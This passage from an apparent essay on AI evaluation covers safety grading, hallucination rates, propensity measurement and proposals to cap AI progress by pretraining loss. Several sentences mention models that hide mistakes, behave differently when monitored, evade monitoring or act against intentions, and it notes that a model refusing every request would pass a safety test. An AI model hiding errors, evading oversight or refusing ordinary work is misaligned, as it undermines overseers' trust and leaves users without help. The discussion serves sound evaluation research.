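| Poor | More than 3 times the reference share |

The reference share comes from small, openly available models. Suppose it is 5%, and a model violates the standard in 6% of its responses. That is 1.2 times the reference, so the model is "good". If MLCommons switched to safer reference models with a share of 2.5%, the same responses would make it "fair", and at 1.8% they would make it "poor".

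Changing Epoch's anchors doesn't change the relative sizes of the gaps between models, but changing the reference for a grade can give different grades to two models that had the same one. Models with shares of 3% and 7% are both "good" against a reference of 5%, but against a reference of 4% the second is only "fair". One reason to accept this is that a buyer may want to know whether a model is about as safe as the alternatives. But if all models became more dangerous together, grades below the top one would stay the same, because only the top grade has a fixed threshold.

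The judges' mistakes matter most for the safest models. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 2% of acceptable responses. A model that never violates the standard would then appear to violate it in 2% of its responses, and could not get the top grade.

A model that passes all 12,000 prompts could still cause harm. The evaluator can be 95% confident only that its violation rate on similar prompts is below about one in 4,000, and someone who deliberately tries unusual prompts may elicit violations much more often. A model that refused every request would also pass every prompt, but it would be useless.

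### Wrong answers as a share of what

On AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate". It divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Here are invented results for two models on 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 40 |
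| Wrong answers | 8 | 24 |
| Questions declined | 2 | 36 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 8% | 24% |

A's hallucination rate is twice B's by the firm's measure, but a third of B's when the denominator is all questions.

Both denominators are reasonable. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly matters to someone who will ask similar questions and believe the answers, because it is how often they will be misled. The firm's rate comes closer to measuring a propensity, because it covers only what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A knows much more, but it nearly always guesses when it doesn't know.

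The firm's rate does not completely separate the propensity from knowledge. Suppose B knew the answers to 12 of the 36 questions it declined, and a new version of B answers them correctly. Its hallucination rate rises from 40% (24 of 60) to 50% (24 of 48), although it makes no new mistakes. The two models' rates also come from different sets of questions, and the ten that A failed are probably harder than most of the 60 that B failed.

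### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise because models become more capable. Ren and colleagues tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used principal component analysis to combine each model's results on capability benchmarks into a single score, then correlated that score with results on safety benchmarks. Several safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Others, including some tests of bias and of flattering the user, did not.

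A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more medicine may really give less dangerous medical advice. But its developer cannot present the higher score as progress in safety research, because the score would probably have risen anyway.

One response is to check safety benchmarks for discriminant validity, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* does. Another is to make the questions so easy that capability hardly affects the answers.

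### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

A model with too little caution takes foolish risks, and one with too much refuses reasonable requests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the standard curve of item response theory with one that rises and then falls. In the standard curve, the chance of success always rises with ability, which suits mathematics because more mathematical ability never makes a sum harder.

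One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues place models on a scale of risk aversion and give this question an "ideal band" from −3 to 1. The basic equation multiplies two S-shaped curves:

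P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

θ is the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band, and *a* sets how steep the sides of the hill are. The first curve falls towards zero when θ is too low, and the second does so when it is too high. If no amount of the propensity can be too much, *u* is infinite, the second curve equals 1, and with *A* = 1 the equation becomes the one that Epoch uses for capabilities.

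*A* corrects a side effect of the multiplication. For a band one unit wide and *a* = 1, the two curves multiply to only 39% at the centre, so even a perfectly balanced model would usually fail. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues choose *A* to make the peak exactly 100%, and they make the sides steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability at the limits near 50%. With their corrections and a starting slope of 1, the chances of picking the best gamble are:

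| Risk aversion | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 54% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

A success rate of 54% could therefore mean that a model is too reckless or too cautious. To find out which, an evaluator needs questions with different bands. On a question with a band from 0 to 4, a model at 1 would usually succeed and a model at −3 would almost always fail.

The band also depends on what counts as success. In the example, success means the highest average payment, but a person who needs $10 for dinner tonight has good reason to take the certain $10. Evaluators face the same problem when they decide how often a model should refuse doubtful requests, because the right amount of caution, unlike the answer to a sum, depends partly on values.

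Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red or blue, taking risks, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Each question has three options, two that suit models at opposite extremes and one that is a bad choice for any model. The questions are easy, so a wrong answer should reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used written rubrics to set the band for each question on a scale from −3 to 3.

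They then gave 12 models instructions that ranged from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured one was at least 0.9, but for seeking company it was 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for a Nemotron model from Nvidia. The high correlations are better evidence than a correlation across different models, because the researchers changed the instructions to the same model and its score changed with them. But they might show only that the models follow instructions.

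Without any instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale. For OpenAI's o1 under one extreme instruction, the estimate for answering beyond its knowledge was −13.68, with a margin of error of 393. The data showed that o1 was very reserved, but not how reserved it was.

The propensity ratings also slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the text supplied, adding the ratings for answering beyond one's knowledge to ADeLe's 18 capability ratings raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not been trained on, and close to zero otherwise. Exam questions leave little room for propensities to affect a model's answers, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect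 them to matter more in long tasks and social settings. None of their four propensities is dangerous in itself, so it is still unclear whether the method works for something like deception.

Voudouris and colleagues would also vary the incentives. A model's tendency to help with something harmful may depend on whether the request sounds justified, whether the user seems vulnerable and whether the model has evidence that someone is monitoring it. Red teams search for the worst response they can provoke. This can prove that a dangerous response is possible, but it does not distinguish a model that misbehaves only in response to an elaborate trick from one that would misbehave in ordinary use.

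### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a capability scale that uses no test questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore track how well their models predict.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. At each point in a text, the evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm and averages over all *N* tokens:

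log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(next token)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.92 and its perplexity is 2.5, as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". It also measures compression, because a program that predicts text better can store it in fewer bits.

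OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had held back from training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, from which the other columns follow:

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
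| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These numbers depend on the text. No model can predict random digits better than one time in ten, so the lowest possible log-perplexity on a text of random digits is 2.3. On a text that a model has memorised, it would be near 0. Code falls in between, and nobody knows how low a model's log-perplexity on it could get. If the lowest possible value for OpenAI's code were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable log-perplexity. If it were 0.3, the same drop would remove about an eighth.

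The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code might exaggerate their progress. Ivanov checked a related point in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by measuring models on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous writing. The results correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to his conclusions. That answers part of the objection, though he tested only models whose weights are public.

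Log-perplexity, the average loss per token, also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. This is a problem of units, and evaluators can solve it by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

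### When two scales disagree about progress

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell roughly six times as fast after the bend, so the result does not depend on taking the logarithm. However, OpenAI's data include only 13 models, and few of them come after the bend.

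Epoch's index began rising faster in 2024, almost two years earlier. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The index rose by about 27 points between the same two models. Most of that gain came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as its developer wants. OpenAI measures loss before reinforcement learning, so the loss cannot reflect gains from it.

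Loss and capability scores can rank the same models differently, and no order-preserving rescaling of either measure could remove that conflict. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives figures from Anthropic in which GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137 against o3's 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) uses the example of GPT-4o, which has about the same loss as o3 but a capability score of 127.

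A realist could say that loss and the index measure different properties. Loss measures how well a model predicts a particular kind of text, and on that reading it is one of the better-founded numbers in AI, with a clear definition and a meaningful zero. It is doubtful as a measure of capability. Lewis compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

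### A proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then agree on the next limit. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, support such a scheme, with safeguards required before each step up.

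Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Ivanov estimated how quickly capability rises without a fall in loss, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its log-perplexity and release date. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The margin of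 error is wide, from 35% to 75% of the current speed, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining might put more effort into other improvements.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss worse without making their models weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. A developer could also do this less obviously. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.70, one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the developer lowers the probability of those tokens to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Each of them adds about 230 to the total loss, which raises the average to about 0.93 and makes the model look slightly worse than GPT-4.

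Auditors could catch a crude trick like this by reading the training code. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once and get a worse score on predicting the next one.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining could increase danger by pushing companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

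### What a limit would have to track

A limit on loss is more like a speed limit than like the fixed value of the Planck constant. If physicists had fixed the constant at a slightly different number, the kilogram would have changed slightly, but nothing would have become more dangerous. People can legitimately agree on a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and nobody can refute that number, but it takes accident statistics to find out whether drivers who keep to it kill fewer people.

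Developers would have a reason to change their models once a limit applied, whereas light behaves the same however people define their units. The link between loss and capability in past models may therefore weaken under an agreement that relies on it.

So far, there is little evidence linking particular values of loss to particular dangers. Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress to expect transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Researchers could start to gather this evidence by checking how much models with the same loss differ in their ability to carry out a cyberattack or evade monitoring. For abilities too dangerous to test directly, Voudouris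 and colleagues suggest extrapolating from performance on harmless tasks that make similar demands, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it.

Danger depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and much of what shapes those tendencies happens after OpenAI has measured the model's loss. After the same pretraining, one model could learn to report its mistakes and another to hide them. Kaplan wants companies to track three things besides loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three are closer than loss to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, and measuring overall capability brings back the disputes about which tasks to include and which steps on the scale count as equal.

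Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways of slowing AI development, but they still favour a limit on loss. They would want an independent party to apply it, and they worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and then use them all at once when the limit rose. They think that AI is already advancing faster than safety and security measures can keep up with, and that a limit would give those measures more time even if loss tracked danger only roughly.
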